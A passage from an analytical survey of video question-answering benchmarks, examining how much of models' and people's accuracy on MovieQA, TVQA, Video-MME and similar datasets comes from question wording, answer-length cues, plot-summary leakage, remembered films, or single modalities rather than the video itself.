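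### Recent models

Newer published blind scores for MovieQA and TVQA are hard to find, although TVQA is still in use. *LongVideoAgent* (2025) tests a system of cooperating models on TVQA and TVQA+, with the supplied subtitles as its main source of text. A current model would probably beat RoBERTa's blind scores, because it is far larger and its training text may well include episode summaries, film plots and even the datasets' own questions. Only a new blind test would show how much of a 2026 TVQA score comes from the clip.

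In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues ran that test on three newer benchmarks, giving 17 models the questions and answer options without video or subtitles. Video-MME covers general video understanding, Video-MMMU covers expert knowledge from several disciplines, and MMVU asks college-level questions. The table shows some of the models' scores.

| Model | Video-MME | Video-MMMU | MMVU |
|---|---|---|---|
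| Chance | 25.0% | 9.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 39.2% | 29.8% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 44.3% | 43.9% | 56.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (cannot process images) | 45.0% | 37.9% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5 | 48.2% | 41.0% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.3% | 52.7% | 61.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.3% | 52.7% | 60.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.2% | 61.1% | 63.4% |

None of these models had to train on the benchmark's questions first, as RoBERTa did. GPT-OSS-120B has never processed an image, yet its 45.0% on Video-MME is higher than the 39.9% that Video-LLaVA, an older video model, scored with the video. A separate test in *An Empirical Study for Representations of Videos in Video Question Answering* (2025) gave similar results. Without any video, models of the 7B size beat random choice by at least 15 points, and 72B models by at least 20, on Video-MME and another benchmark called LongVideoBench. (The B stands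 for billions of parameters.)

Zhang and colleagues conclude that text alone is enough to answer 40–60% of the questions in such benchmarks, but this is an overestimate because it includes lucky guesses. After correction for guessing, Gemini 3.1 Pro's blind scores correspond to about 44% on Video-MME, 57% on Video-MMMU and 54% on MMVU, and GPT-5's to 31%, 35% and 47%. These shares are still large, and four of the six exceed RoBERTa's 36% on TVQA.

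The team also split each model's full score into text-only accuracy and visual gain. The split for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with 64 frames per video follows, with chance accuracy separated from the rest of the text-only score.

| | Video-MME | Video-MMMU | MMVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25.0 | 9.8 | 19.8 |
| Blind gap | 14.2 | 20.0 | 28.8 |
| Visual gain | 23.1 | 16.8 | 14.0 |
| Accuracy with the video | 62.3% | 46.6% | 62.6% |

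Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the performance on these benchmarks to language. For this model on Video-MME, that is true only if the accuracy expected from random guessing is counted as part of language's contribution, because the video adds more to accuracy than the wording does. On the other two benchmarks, the wording adds more.

They also compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the larger 32B version, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. More worryingly, the larger and newer models had higher text-only accuracy, but their visual gain was often flat or lower, as it was for the invented Model B.

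However, part of a fall in visual gain can come from higher blind accuracy, which leaves less room for improvement. Gemini 3.1 Pro answers 58.2% of Video-MME blind, so it can gain at most 41.8 points from the video. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers 39.2% blind, so it can gain up to 60.8 points, and its actual gain of 23.1 points is 38% of that. If Gemini used the video equally well and also gained 38% of its available room, its visual gain would be only about 16 points, seven fewer than Qwen's. A flat or falling gain therefore doesn't prove that newer models use the video less well, but higher blind accuracy does leave the benchmark less room to measure how well they use it.

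A higher score can sometimes reflect better use of the video. Lee (2026), in *Accuracy Without Grounding*, tested twenty models on the original videos and again with every frame replaced by a black screen. On 462 questions from the benchmark MVBench, InternVL2-8B was clearly more accurate than Qwen2-VL-7B with the video, but the two were statistically indistinguishable on the black screen, so InternVL2's lead came from using the video. On Video-MME, the same two models differed reliably on the black screen but not with the video. Neither model is a larger or newer version of the other, so Lee's result doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues' finding about scaling.

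Blind scores can also be too low. The Video-MME paper reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored under 15% without the video and cited this as evidence that its questions require the video, but random guessing would have scored 25%. Zhang and colleagues found that earlier Gemini models often refused to answer when they had no video, and each refusal counted as a wrong answer. When the prompt told it to make its best guess and not refuse, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 41.4%. Researchers should check a blind score well below chance for refusals before taking it as evidence that the questions require the video.

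In October 2026, *Video-Index* extended the blind test to 115 multiple-choice benchmarks from the past five years, so it left out MovieQA, TVQA and MarioQA. On 30 of the 115, a model given only the text scored within five points of Gemini 3.5 Flash with the video, or higher. Some of these 30 are easy to guess, and others are so hard that the video hardly helped. The gap between the scores with and without the video reached 71 points on one benchmark. Several benchmarks, including TempCompass and Vinoground, had blind scores slightly below chance.

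The same audit compared a model's blind answers to 289 Video-MME questions with its answers when given 32 frames. With the frames, 85 wrong answers became right and 31 right answers (about one in nine of all the questions) became wrong. The net gain was 54 questions, or about 19 points, but the frames changed the outcome on 116 questions, more than twice as many.

Removing the options lowers blind scores, though not to zero. For *SF20K Competition 2025* (2026), a contest on questions about short films, models wrote their own answers and another model judged them. GPT-5-mini scored 14.7% with only the question. Chance is close to zero without options, so nearly all of that score is beyond luck, unless the judge was too lenient. It is not far below RoBERTa's corrected MovieQA score of 22%, and it is almost half of the 30.7% that the contest's baseline model scored with 512 frames and subtitles.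 The organisers, however, took the 14.7% as confirmation that nobody can guess the answers without watching.

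## What in the questions and answers gives the right one away?

RoBERTa beat random guessing on MovieQA and TVQA even when given only the answer options, so the options must contain patterns that a program can learn. Some are simple enough to exploit without training.

### Longer answers

The right option is longer on average than a wrong one, at 5.6 words to 5.1 in MovieQA and 5.2 to 4.6 in TVQA. Tapaswi and colleagues and Lei and colleagues each tested a rule that always picks the longest option, which scored 25.33% on MovieQA and 30.22% on TVQA, where chance is 20%. Always picking the shortest option scored 14.56% on MovieQA. People who answered the same TVQA questions without the video scored 32.61%, only slightly better than the longest-option rule, even though some of them probably knew the series.

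The gap in average length is about half a word in both datasets, yet the rule gains twice as much on TVQA. The rule's score depends on how often the right option is the longest of the five, and the average gap doesn't determine that. A half-word gap could come from right options that are slightly longer almost every time, or from a few that are much longer.

Tapaswi and colleagues attribute the length gap between right and wrong answers to the difficulty of making up long false answers. Writers also have a reason to add detail to a right answer, to make it indisputable, but not to a wrong one. Both explanations predict a bigger gap where answers are long, and TVQA's figures fit. Right answers to "why" questions average 9.0 words and wrong ones 7.7, while for "who" questions the averages are 3.1 and 3.0.

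Answer length explains only some of a trained model's advantage over chance. Always choosing the longest option beats chance by about 5 points on MovieQA and 10 on TVQA, roughly a third of RoBERTa's margin on each dataset when it sees only the questions and answers. This doesn't prove that RoBERTa relied on length, since its clues may overlap with length or be unrelated to it.

In November 2026 Piercy and colleagues reported how well simple text rules do on six newer benchmarks, and compared the results with the blind accuracy of Gemini 3.6 Flash, a current Google model. The rules use the wording of the question and the options and involve no trained model.

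| Benchmark | Chance | Simple rules | Blind Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA (2021) | 20.0% | 23.0% | 40.3% |
| EgoSchema (2023) | 20.0% | 29.7% | 47.6% |
| LVBench (2024) | 25.0% | 29.2% | 40.4% |
| QBench-Video (2024) | 37.3% | 40.2% | 49.4% |
| Perception Test (2025) | 31.6% | 35.7% | 37.8% |
| Video-MME v2 (2026) | 12.8% | 19.9% | 26.7% |

On average, the rules again account for about a third of the blind gap, but the proportion varies a lot between datasets. They account for most of Gemini's gap on Perception Test and very little of it on NExT-QA.

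Piercy and colleagues also ruled out the position of the right option, a clue that affects some multiple-choice tests. When they hid both the question and the options and asked Gemini for a letter, it scored close to chance on all six benchmarks. Shuffling the options changed its normal scores by at most 1.3 points.

Dataset makers still write right answers that are longer than the wrong ones unless they check for this. *VideoACE* (2026), a benchmark about brief actions, reports that the right option was longer than every other option in 42.7% of its 1,000 draft questions. Editing cut that to 8.5%. In a second set of 1,000 questions about the same 100 videos, the figure fell from 32.6% to 6.3%. Ties may explain much of the drop, because editing also made the options very similar in length. Without ties, the right one of four options should be the longest about a quarter of the time, so 8.5%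 would itself be a clue that the longest option is wrong.

### Wrong options

Borrowing answers from other questions is a cheaper way to make distractors than having people write them. Lei and colleagues compared the two methods by replacing TVQA's distractors with randomly drawn right answers to other questions about the same series, then retraining their model. The table shows the model's accuracy on the validation questions.

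| What the model had besides the question and options | Human-written distractors | Random distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 43.03% | 84.64% |
| Subtitles | 62.99% | 90.94% |
| Video and subtitles | 64.70% | 91.55% |

Lei and colleagues are clearly right that human-written distractors are harder, and the top row suggests why. With those distractors, the same model scored 42.77% with neither video nor subtitles, so the video raised its accuracy by only a quarter of a point. The same video features seem unlikely to add 40 points more when the distractors are random, so most of the 84.64% presumably comes from matching the options to the question. For example, "a martini glass" can't be the reason Penny left the room, and a program can learn that without a clip. Lei and colleagues did not publish a score for random distractors with neither video nor subtitles, which would have settled the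 matter.

Random distractors have the advantage of matching right answers in typical length and style, because each is the right answer to some other question. TVQA's workers wrote distractors that fit the question, but this introduced differences between how they write true answers and how they write false ones. As a compromise, TGIF-QA's software chose borrowed answers that resemble the right one. Lei and colleagues object that a borrowed answer may paraphrase the right one, which leaves the question with two correct options.

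Tapaswi and colleagues also found that similarity between the options can help give away the right answer in MovieQA. They converted each option into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then picked the option most similar to the other four. With SkipThoughts, a method that represents whole sentences, this scored 28.14%, better than picking the longest option. Picking the option least like the others scored 14.91%. A likely reason is that people invent distractors by varying the right answer. If the right answer is that a man shot his brother in the kitchen, the distractors may change the brother, the room or the weapon, so the right answer shares something with each of them.

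Tapaswi and colleagues also tried picking the option that shares the most distinctive words with the question. This scored only 12.97%, well below the 20% expected by chance. They explain the low score by saying that words from the question rarely appear in the answer, but that alone would give a score near chance. Wrong options must repeat the question's words more often than right ones do, so repeating them is a clue that an option is wrong.

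On TVQA, the same kind of word matching did about the same as chance (19.47%). Lei and colleagues also tried answering each test question by finding the closest question in the training set and picking the option most like that question's right answer. The best version scored 24.27%, so near-duplicate questions don't explain how their trained model reached 43.50%.

### The people who wrote the questions

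TVQA's 1,413 question writers wrote about 108 questions each on average, but a few wrote thousands. Yang and colleagues obtained the writers' IDs from TVQA's makers to test whether RoBERTa was learning individual writers' habits. They could not run this test on MovieQA because they had no writer IDs for it.

One study took 1,980 training questions and 220 test questions from each of the ten most prolific question writers. It fine-tuned RoBERTa separately on each writer's questions and tested each model, without any clips, on all ten writers' questions. Accuracy was usually highest when the training and test questions came from the same writer.

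RoBERTa's accuracy varied widely by question writer. When it was trained and tested on the same person's questions, it scored 90.0% on a writer labelled w118, 64.5% on w14, 31.4% on w24 and 24.6% on w313. With 220 test questions, a score near 25% has a margin of error of about six points either way, so the 24.6% is compatible with pure guessing, and the difference between w24 and w313 could be luck. Luck can't explain the 90.0%, which the model reached without seeing the clips, after training on fewer than 2,000 examples. Yang and colleagues do not identify the habit that made w118's answers so predictable.

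Their second experiment used the same ten writers. RoBERTa scored 50.59% when the training and validation questions came from all ten. They then trained it on nine writers' questions and tested it on the tenth's, leaving out a different writer each time. The score was below 50.59% for every writer except w118, on whose questions the model did 23.22 points better.

Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that RoBERTa does worse with unfamiliar writers. The nine-out-of-ten result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 50.59% is an average over all ten writers. RoBERTa will score below that average on a writer whose questions are hard to guess, even if it has trained on that writer's questions. A fairer test would compare each writer's score with the score RoBERTa got after training on that writer, which Yang and colleagues give in their text for four of the ten.

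| Writer | RoBERTa trained on that writer | RoBERTa trained on the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| w118 | 90.0% | 73.8% |
| w14 | 64.5% | 48.9% |
| w24 | 31.4% | 30.5% |
| w313 | 24.6% | 30.0% |

For the two writers whose answers were easy to guess, RoBERTa scored about 16 points lower when it had not trained on their work, even though it had many more training questions from other people. For the two whose answers were hard to guess, the changes were within the margin of error, since RoBERTa's scores on their questions were already low.

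Averaged over all ten writers, RoBERTa's score on an unfamiliar writer was about 42.4%, 8 points below its score on familiar ones. That drop is a rough estimate of how much writers' personal habits help the model. The score was still more than 22 points above chance, so most of what RoBERTa learned from these writers applies to people it has not trained on. This suggests it relies on habits that many writers share, such as giving right answers more detail, or on common sense. These results cover only ten people, who together wrote about a seventh of the dataset. A typical TVQA worker wrote too few questions for anyone to run the same test.

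### From one dataset to another

Yang and colleagues tested RoBERTa across datasets, reasoning that if it had learned common sense about stories, it should do well on any set of story questions. It scored 31.18% on TVQA after training on MovieQA, and 33.45% on MovieQA after training on TVQA. Both scores are lower than when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. They concluded that the model had learned tricks specific to each dataset.

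Training on TVQA helped RoBERTa guess answers on MovieQA much more than training on MovieQA helped it on TVQA. The frozen model had already scored 30.75% on TVQA, and training on MovieQA added almost nothing to that. On MovieQA, however, the frozen model scored 22.52% and the model trained on TVQA scored 33.45%, only four points below the model trained on MovieQA. Most of what helps a model guess answers about films could therefore be learned from questions about television series. TVQA's much larger training set probably helped.

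Yang and colleagues suggest that bias that transfers may not be so bad, because a model that has it may have learned some common sense. Common sense is useful, but a question that a model can answer with common sense alone doesn't test whether the model understood the clip.

### "Why" is easier to guess than "who"

Tapaswi and colleagues described MovieQA's "why" and "how" questions as requiring both the pictures and the dialogue, unlike simpler questions about who did what. But Yang and colleagues found that RoBERTa's blind accuracy on MovieQA was more than ten points higher for these questions than for "what", "who" and "where" questions. On TVQA, its blind accuracy was again highest for "why" questions, and "who" questions remained hard.

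The blind model that Lei and colleagues trained in 2018 shows a similar but smaller difference on TVQA:

| First word of the question | Blind accuracy | Extra words in right options |
|---|---|---|
| Why | 45.23% | 1.3 |
| What | 44.11% | 0.6 |
| Where | 42.58% | 0.4 |
| How | 41.17% | 0.6 |
| Who | 36.55% | 0.1 |

The last column shows the difference between the average lengths of right and wrong options, which roughly follows the accuracy. Length is probably only part of the explanation. A reason for an action can be more or less plausible and takes many words to express, so a model can find many clues in it. The options for a "who" question are usually names, and the names Leonard and Howard alone give no clue to which of them opened the door. Blind accuracy on "who" questions is still well above chance, perhaps because some characters appear more often than others and because a question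 that mentions Sheldon usually rules him out as the answer.

A dataset maker who adds "why" questions to make a test more demanding may therefore be adding the questions that least need the video.

### Word vectors trained on the plots

Jasani, Girdhar and Ramanan (2019), in *Are we asking the right questions in MovieQA?*, claimed that a program could answer about half of MovieQA's questions without using the films. Their program was far simpler than competing programs and relied on word2vec, which gives each word a list of 300 numbers, called a vector, and adjusts the vectors so that words found near each other in a body of text end up with similar ones.

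1. It looked up the vector of each word in the question and averaged them.
2. It did the same for each of the five options.
3. It multiplied every average by a table of weights, the only part of the program that trained on MovieQA's questions, and scaled the results to the same length.
4. It picked the option whose vector was most similar to the question's.

The important decision was which text to train the vectors on. MovieQA came with vectors trained on about 1,400 Wikipedia plot summaries, including those of all 408 films in the dataset. Jasani and colleagues trained their own, called WikiWord vectors, only on the plots of MovieQA films. In this smaller body of text, "Quidditch" is close to "Harry" and to little else.

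On MovieQA's public leaderboard, Jasani and colleagues' program scored 46.98% in the category that allowed both video and subtitles. The best published rival, which used both, scored 41.41%, and an anonymous entry scored 45.31%. The program also led the categories for subtitles (44.01%), film scripts (45.49%) and audio descriptions (49.65%), although it used none of these three sources.

One of their examples, from *The Devil's Advocate*, asks what Eddie is suffering from, according to Milton. The options are a drug addiction, borderline personality disorder, generalized anxiety disorder, paranoid schizophrenia and manic depression. In the plot summary, Milton says that Eddie is suffering from manic depression. The summary mentions none of the other conditions, so only the right option contains words whose vectors are close to those of Eddie and Milton. The program fails when the words in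 a wrong option are closer. Asked where the scene "106 winters after the Fall" takes place, it picked "Fall" instead of "Big Isle".

Jasani and colleagues then varied the training text and tested the program on questions about the films in MovieQA's validation set. The program did much better when the training text included the plots of those films.

| Text used to train the word vectors | Accuracy on validation questions |
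|---|---|
| Plots of training and validation films | 49.88% |
| Plots of validation films only | 41.98% |
| Plots of validation films and of films outside both sets | 36.11% |
| Plots of training films only | 19.30% |
| Plots of training films and of films outside both sets | 19.63% |
| Plots of films outside both sets | 18.17% |
| Google News articles | 20.31% |

The program did well when the text included the plots of the films in the questions, even if it had never trained on a MovieQA question. Without those plots, it was at chance. With the weights in step 3 left untrained, vectors from the validation plots scored 40.51% on the validation questions and 20.30% on the training questions. Vectors from the training plots scored 18.39% on the validation questions and 40.19% on the training questions.

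These results support Yang and colleagues' objection that a program with such vectors is not blind. Any clue in the wording of MovieQA's questions would remain whichever plots the vectors came from, and the program found none. Jasani and colleagues called their finding a language bias of the dataset, but they mostly measured a leak from the plots. RoBERTa's blind accuracy of 37.33% is a better estimate of how much the wording gives away.

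Jasani and colleagues could reply that the benchmark's rules allowed them to use plots, and they never showed the program which plot belonged to which question. The study's most important result is that rivals who used the vectors supplied with MovieQA were using the same leaked information in a more diluted form, which casts doubt on every leaderboard score built on those vectors. Jasani and colleagues showed this by running the Layered Memory Network, the highest-ranked entry with public code, with three sets of vectors.

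| Input to the Layered Memory Network | Google News vectors | MovieQA's supplied vectors | WikiWord vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 24.71% | 38.70% | 50.00% |
| With subtitles | 25.16% | 36.45% | 47.62% |
| With video | 27.87% | 36.45% | 50.67% |
| With video and subtitles | 25.39% | 40.06% | 48.87% |

Using different vectors changed the score by up to 25 points, while adding video and subtitles changed it by at most about three. So for at least one leading model, nearly all of the accuracy above chance came from plot summaries that the model was not supposed to need.

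The study also shows that a program using only information about which words occur near each other in MovieQA's plot summaries can answer half the questions, because the annotators wrote the questions from those summaries. Jasani and colleagues noticed that the right option often contains names and words from the relevant part of the plot when the wrong ones do not. This is a flaw in the wrong options, but only someone with the plot can exploit it.

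They repeated the experiment on TVQA, and their program scored almost the same with vectors from Google News (32.76%) as with vectors from TVQA's subtitles (32.66%). They took this as a sign that TVQA controls better for bias, but the tests aren't comparable. TVQA comes with no plot summaries, so they used subtitles, and vectors from subtitles had also failed on MovieQA, scoring 26.41%. Summaries of the TVQA episodes might have helped. In the same experiment, the blind model supplied with TVQA scored 39.61% when its word vectors started out as random numbers, so the clues it found were in the questions and options themselves.

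### Films and series that a model remembers

In 2015, Tapaswi and colleagues found that workers did better on questions that revealed the film, for example by naming Darth Vader. A large language model has trained on far more text about films than any worker has read, and that text can include synopses, reviews, scripts and subtitles.

Ghermi, Wang and colleagues measured the effect in *Long Story Short* (2024). For the 2026 journal version, they gave language models a film's title and a question about it, without the clip or any answer options, and had another model judge the answers. The best model answered 79.2% of the MovieQA questions correctly, which is higher than any model from the 2010s scored with the clips and five options to choose from. On SF20K-Test, a set of questions they wrote about amateur short films, no model exceeded 24.0%.

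Accuracy on MovieQA ranged from 10.2% to 79.2% and rose with the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge. Ghermi and colleagues use the slope of this relationship as a leakage score. MovieQA's slope is 1.065, so each extra point on MMLU-Pro goes with about one extra point on MovieQA from the title alone. The slope is 0.550 for TVQA and 0.174 for SF20K-Test. TVQA's lower score makes sense because its workers watched the clips and often asked about details that no episode summary is likely to mention, such as the beer bottle in Robin's hand. The score measures how fast accuracy rises with general knowledge, not how high accuracy is.

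To check that the models were recognising the films, they gave GPT-4 progressively less to go on.

| What GPT-4 had | MovieQA | SF20K-Test |
|---|---|---|
| Question and film title | 71.3% | 18.3% |
| Question only | 53.9% | 17.1% |
| Question with characters' names replaced | 31.4% | 15.9% |

Removing the title lowered GPT-4's score on MovieQA by 17.4 points to 53.9%, and replacing names such as Harry Potter with placeholders lowered it by another 22.5 points to 31.4%. So the names in a question are often enough to identify the film, which is the Darth Vader effect on a much larger scale. The 53.9% is an ordinary blind score, and it is well above RoBERTa's 37.33%, although RoBERTa had the answer options. Some of the remaining 31.4% is probably guesswork or generous marking. The judging model agreed with people's rankings of answers 76.6% of the time and passed 15.9% of the answers about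 obscure films.

Two further experiments are hard to explain unless the models remembered the films. In the first, a model scored 57.0% on MovieQA when given the correct title, 36.3% with no title, and 20.3% with the title of a different well-known film, presumably because it answered about the wrong film. (These scores are lower than those in the table for the same conditions, so the two sets of results are best not compared directly.) In the second, Ghermi and colleagues generated questions from synopses of the 50 most popular films of each year. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored over 80% on films released before 2021, and much lower on films released after their training data ended. The later films on which they still scored well were mostly ones such as *Dune: Part Two* and *Wicked*, whose stories already existed in other forms.

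Choosing less famous films reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Zaranis, Farinhas and colleagues chose 53 old films for *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Movies?* (2025), partly because the films had few user reviews online. They wrote 868 pairs of statements about the films, each pairing a true statement with a similar false one. A model judges each statement separately and gets credit only if it is right about both, so random answers earn 25%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 45.4% when given only a film's title and year of release, higher than the 37.9% it scored with frames from the whole film and no subtitles.

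Gemini scored only 27.9% when given a Wikipedia synopsis of the film, compared with 45.4% in the title test, where it had to rely on memory. If it had remembered only a synopsis, giving it one should have worked at least as well. It may have remembered more detailed text, such as a script. It may also have rejected any statement that the synopsis did not mention, which would make it wrong about the true statement in each pair. Zaranis and colleagues did notice that several models tend to reject too many statements. They did not test the statements without a title, so some of the 45.4% could come from false statements that sound less likely than the true ones.

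*Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films* (Bamman, Chang and colleagues, 2026) also lacks a test that separates memory of the films from clues in the wording. Seven of the researchers watched 61 popular Hollywood films, the latest from 1963, and wrote 779 questions with four options each. Given only the film's title and year with each question, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 39.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 40.7% and GPT-5.5 38.8%, where chance is 25%. Bamman and colleagues attribute this to memory, because the models did best on questions about symbolism and the portrayal of social groups, which critics discuss often, and worse on questions about specific images. But a model can also guess what washing dishes symbolises in a song by reasoning about the options. Without a run that withheld the title, the margin of about 15 points over chance is a combined figure for memory and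 wording.

Models can also sometimes recognise a film from its frames. Bamman and colleagues showed models runs of five frames and asked which film they came from. Gemini 3 Flash named the exact title 28.4% of the time, GPT-5-mini 3.3% and Claude Haiku 4.5 2.1%. A model that recognises a film could then answer from what it remembers of the plot. That answer would count towards its visual gain, although the model had used the pictures only to identify the film.

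## Do the questions need the pictures, the dialogue and more than one frame?

A model that scores higher with a clip than without it has used something in the clip, but that could be the dialogue, the pictures or one frame out of hundreds. Each channel of information (frames, subtitles or sound) is a modality, and a dataset has a modality bias if one modality is enough to answer most of its questions. Tapaswi and colleagues wrote that most of MovieQA's questions require both vision and dialogue, because the pictures identify the scene and the dialogue supplies the answer. Lei and colleagues designed TVQA's two-part questions to require both as well. Critics replied that models relied mostly on the subtitles. MarioQA's clips have no dialogue, so the only issue there is how many frames a program needs.

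### What people can answer from one modality

In their human test of TVQA, Lei and colleagues had one group of workers answer with only the video and another with only the subtitles. The table compares these groups with one that had neither and one that had both. The last column applies the usual correction for guessing, but replaces chance accuracy with the 32.61% scored by the group that had neither.

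| What people had besides the question and options | Accuracy | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.61% | 0% |
| Video | 61.96% | 44% |
| Subtitles | 73.03% | 60% |
| Video and subtitles | 89.41% | 84% |

Lei and colleagues concluded that both visual and textual understanding are essential. That is true of the dataset as a whole, because people lost 16 points without the video and 27 without the subtitles. But this doesn't mean that any single question needs both. People could get the same scores on a dataset where no question required combining the two, if they could answer 24% of the questions only from the video, 41% only from the subtitles and 19% from either, and could not answer the other 16%.

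The scores also fit a very different mix of questions. If the subtitles were enough for every question that people could answer from the video, then 44% of the questions could be answered from either modality alone, 16% would need the subtitles, and 24% would need both. So the share of TVQA questions that need both lies between zero and about a quarter, assuming that extra information never led anyone to a worse answer. Even the evidence that Lei and colleagues collected for their claim suggests that most of the questions need only one modality.

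Tapaswi and colleagues did not run a comparable test on MovieQA, so nobody measured how much the clips or the subtitles would have helped people.

### What the early models could use

Video helped Lei and colleagues' own model far less than it helped people. The researchers tested three ways of representing the frames, each with and without subtitles, on the same 7,623 questions.

| How the model received the video | Without subtitles | With subtitles |
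|---|---|---|
| No video | 43.50% | 62.69% |
| Features of whole frames | 42.87% | 63.44% |
| Features of regions within frames | 43.01% | 63.06% |
| Names of the objects detected | 43.84% | 66.46% |

Without subtitles, the video raised people's accuracy by 29 points and the model's by a third of a point at most. With two of the three video representations, the model did slightly worse than it did blind. TVQA's pictures clearly contain information that a 2018 model couldn't extract, so the model's low scores are poor evidence that the questions don't need the pictures.

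Adding the video to the subtitles gained between 0.4 and 3.8 points. The gain was largest when the model read a list of the objects that a detector had recognised in the frames, such as "white basket".

The gain also varied with the type of question. Lei and colleagues gave the model only the moment that the question writer had marked, and compared its accuracy using subtitles alone with its accuracy using subtitles and video. Adding video raised accuracy on "where" questions from 56.97% to as much as 63.71%, and on "what" questions from 62.29% to as much as 66.05%. These two types make up two-thirds of the dataset. On "why" questions, which were also the easiest to guess blind, the best result with video was 78.77%, against 78.65% without. On "who" questions, video lowered accuracy slightly.

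A program can use the dialogue without understanding it. Lei and colleagues' rule of picking the option that shares the most distinctive words with the subtitles scored 49.59%, six points more than their trained blind model. Two similar rules that compared general meaning instead of exact words scored only 23.74% and 26.93%, so the clue was the repetition of particular words. Lei and colleagues found this unsurprising, since people who have just watched a scene tend to ask about specific things its characters mention. A good part of the 62.69% the model reached with subtitles could therefore come from word matching.

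Tapaswi and colleagues reported results from two methods on MovieQA. The better one was a memory network, which finds the lines or shots most similar to the question and compares a weighted average of them with each option. The other looks for a stretch of the story that resembles both the question and an option.

| Method | Video | Subtitles | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory network | 23.1% | 38.0% | 34.2% |
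| Search for a similar stretch | 21.6% | 22.3% | 21.9% |

Accuracy with video alone is close to the 20% expected by chance, and adding video to the subtitles lowered the memory network's accuracy by almost four points. Tapaswi and colleagues combined the two only at the end, by merging the scores computed from each for the answer options. Merging nearly random scores with better ones usually lowers accuracy, so the drop doesn't show that the footage is irrelevant.

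Two other results from Tapaswi and colleagues suggest that the pictures are relevant. They treated audio descriptions as "a proxy for a perfect vision system", and the memory network scored 33.0% with them, ten points more than with the footage. It scored 42.3% with film scripts, which contain descriptions of the action as well as dialogue, compared with 38.0% with subtitles. These comparisons are loose, because only 60 of the 408 films had audio descriptions and 199 had scripts. The scripts also name the speakers, which MovieQA's subtitles don't.

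The memory network's MovieQA scores all came from a model that used word vectors trained on plot summaries, the leak that Jasani and colleagues exposed. A later model with such vectors scored about as high without any subtitles, so the memory network's 38.0% may owe little to the dialogue. The early MovieQA scores therefore can't show whether the questions need the pictures, the dialogue or both.

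### Labelling the questions one by one

Winterbottom, Xiao and colleagues (2020) concluded in *On Modality Bias in the TVQA Dataset* that TVQA has an inherent bias towards subtitles. They took the simple model that came with the dataset and improved only its text processing, using the language model BERT. It scored 72.13%, more than the 70.50% of STAGE, a much more complex system. They proposed separate subsets of questions for which models use one modality or both.

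Better language processing clearly helped, but BERT processes the questions and options as well as the subtitles. In the blind tests of TVQA, a model that used BERT scored about four points higher than the original blind model. Some of Winterbottom and colleagues' gain could therefore come from better guessing, and the rest shows what their model relied on. Neither part is direct evidence of what a question requires.

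Labelling the questions is a more direct approach. In *Modality Shifting Attention Network for Multi-modal Video Question Answering*, Kim, Ma and colleagues (2020) labelled about 5,000 of TVQA's 15,252 validation questions by which modality a program needs to find the right moment and which it needs to find the answer there. For "What did Phoebe say after the group hug?", a program needs the video to find the moment and the subtitles to find the answer. TVQA's makers had hoped their two-part format would encourage this combination.

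Their network correctly answered 86% of the questions with answers in the subtitles and 60% of those with answers in the video. Its accuracy on the whole validation set was 70.79%. If the labelled questions are typical of the rest, about 42% of the answers are in the subtitles and 58% in the video. The dataset therefore doesn't seem to rely mainly on dialogue, and the gap in accuracy is consistent with the network being better at using subtitles than video.

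However, a label based on a question's wording describes what the question appears to need. A person may be able to answer the group-hug question without finding the hug, if only one of the five options is something Phoebe says in the clip. This may be common, judging by another of the network's results. When Kim and colleagues removed the part of the network that searches for the relevant moment and tested it on the full clip, it scored 69.89%. It scored 71.62%, less than two points more, when they gave it the exact moment the question writer had marked.

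In *Read, Look or Listen?*, Madvil, Bitton and Schwartz (2023) applied a three-step method to a version of TVQA that includes sound, and based their labels on what people could answer.

1. They took 650 questions about *Friends* and showed each to three separate groups of five workers. One group saw the frames, another read the subtitles and the third heard the sound. If the majority of a group chose the right answer, they counted the question as answerable from that modality. Workers ticked a box if they remembered the scene, and the team discarded those answers.
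2. They ran MERLOT Reserve, a model that processes frames, text and sound, on the questions with every possible combination of modalities hidden. They then trained a classifier for each modality to predict from the model's outputs whether people could answer the question.
3. They applied the three classifiers to the whole validation set.

The classifiers predicted that people could answer 63% of the questions from the frames, 61% from the subtitles and 62% from the sound. More than 70% of the questions fell into at least two of these groups, and about 99% into at least one. Madvil and colleagues concluded that almost no TVQA question requires a combination of modalities, and that the dataset doesn't favour the subtitles.

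The 99% is probably too high. The classifiers were right on only 74% to 81% of the test questions, and a question counts towards the 99% if any one of the three gives a yes. Classifier errors don't fully explain the figure, because an analysis of the workers' own answers gave similar proportions. But no group of workers saw only the question and options, so their answers have a different weakness. If five workers guessed as well as the people in Lei and colleagues' blind test, at least three of them would be right about 20% of the time. With three groups guessing independently, there would be an almost 50% chance that at least one group's majority was right on a question that needed two modalities.

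According to the human scores from 2018, at most about a quarter of the questions need both the pictures and the dialogue, so the share could be higher than 1%. The two studies nearly agree on the share of questions that need the pictures. Madvil and colleagues found that 26.7% of the questions were answerable from the frames but not from the subtitles or sound. The corresponding figure from Lei and colleagues' scores is 24%, if no question needs both.

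Madvil and colleagues' tests of MERLOT Reserve also help to explain why Winterbottom and colleagues found a bias towards subtitles. The model correctly answered 74% of the questions that people could answer only from the frames, and 94% of those that people could answer only from the subtitles or sound. A study that infers what questions need from what models can do will overstate the importance of text if its models handle text better than images. The evidence from people is more reliable here. TVQA has a modality bias, in that a single modality is usually enough to answer a question, but which one varies from question to question.

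*Assessing Modality Bias in Video Question Answering Benchmarks* (2024) reached a similar conclusion using large language models that can process video. It sorted 1,019 TVQA questions and found many that a model answered correctly from any single modality. In LifeQA, a dataset about everyday life, only 2% of the questions required a combination of modalities.

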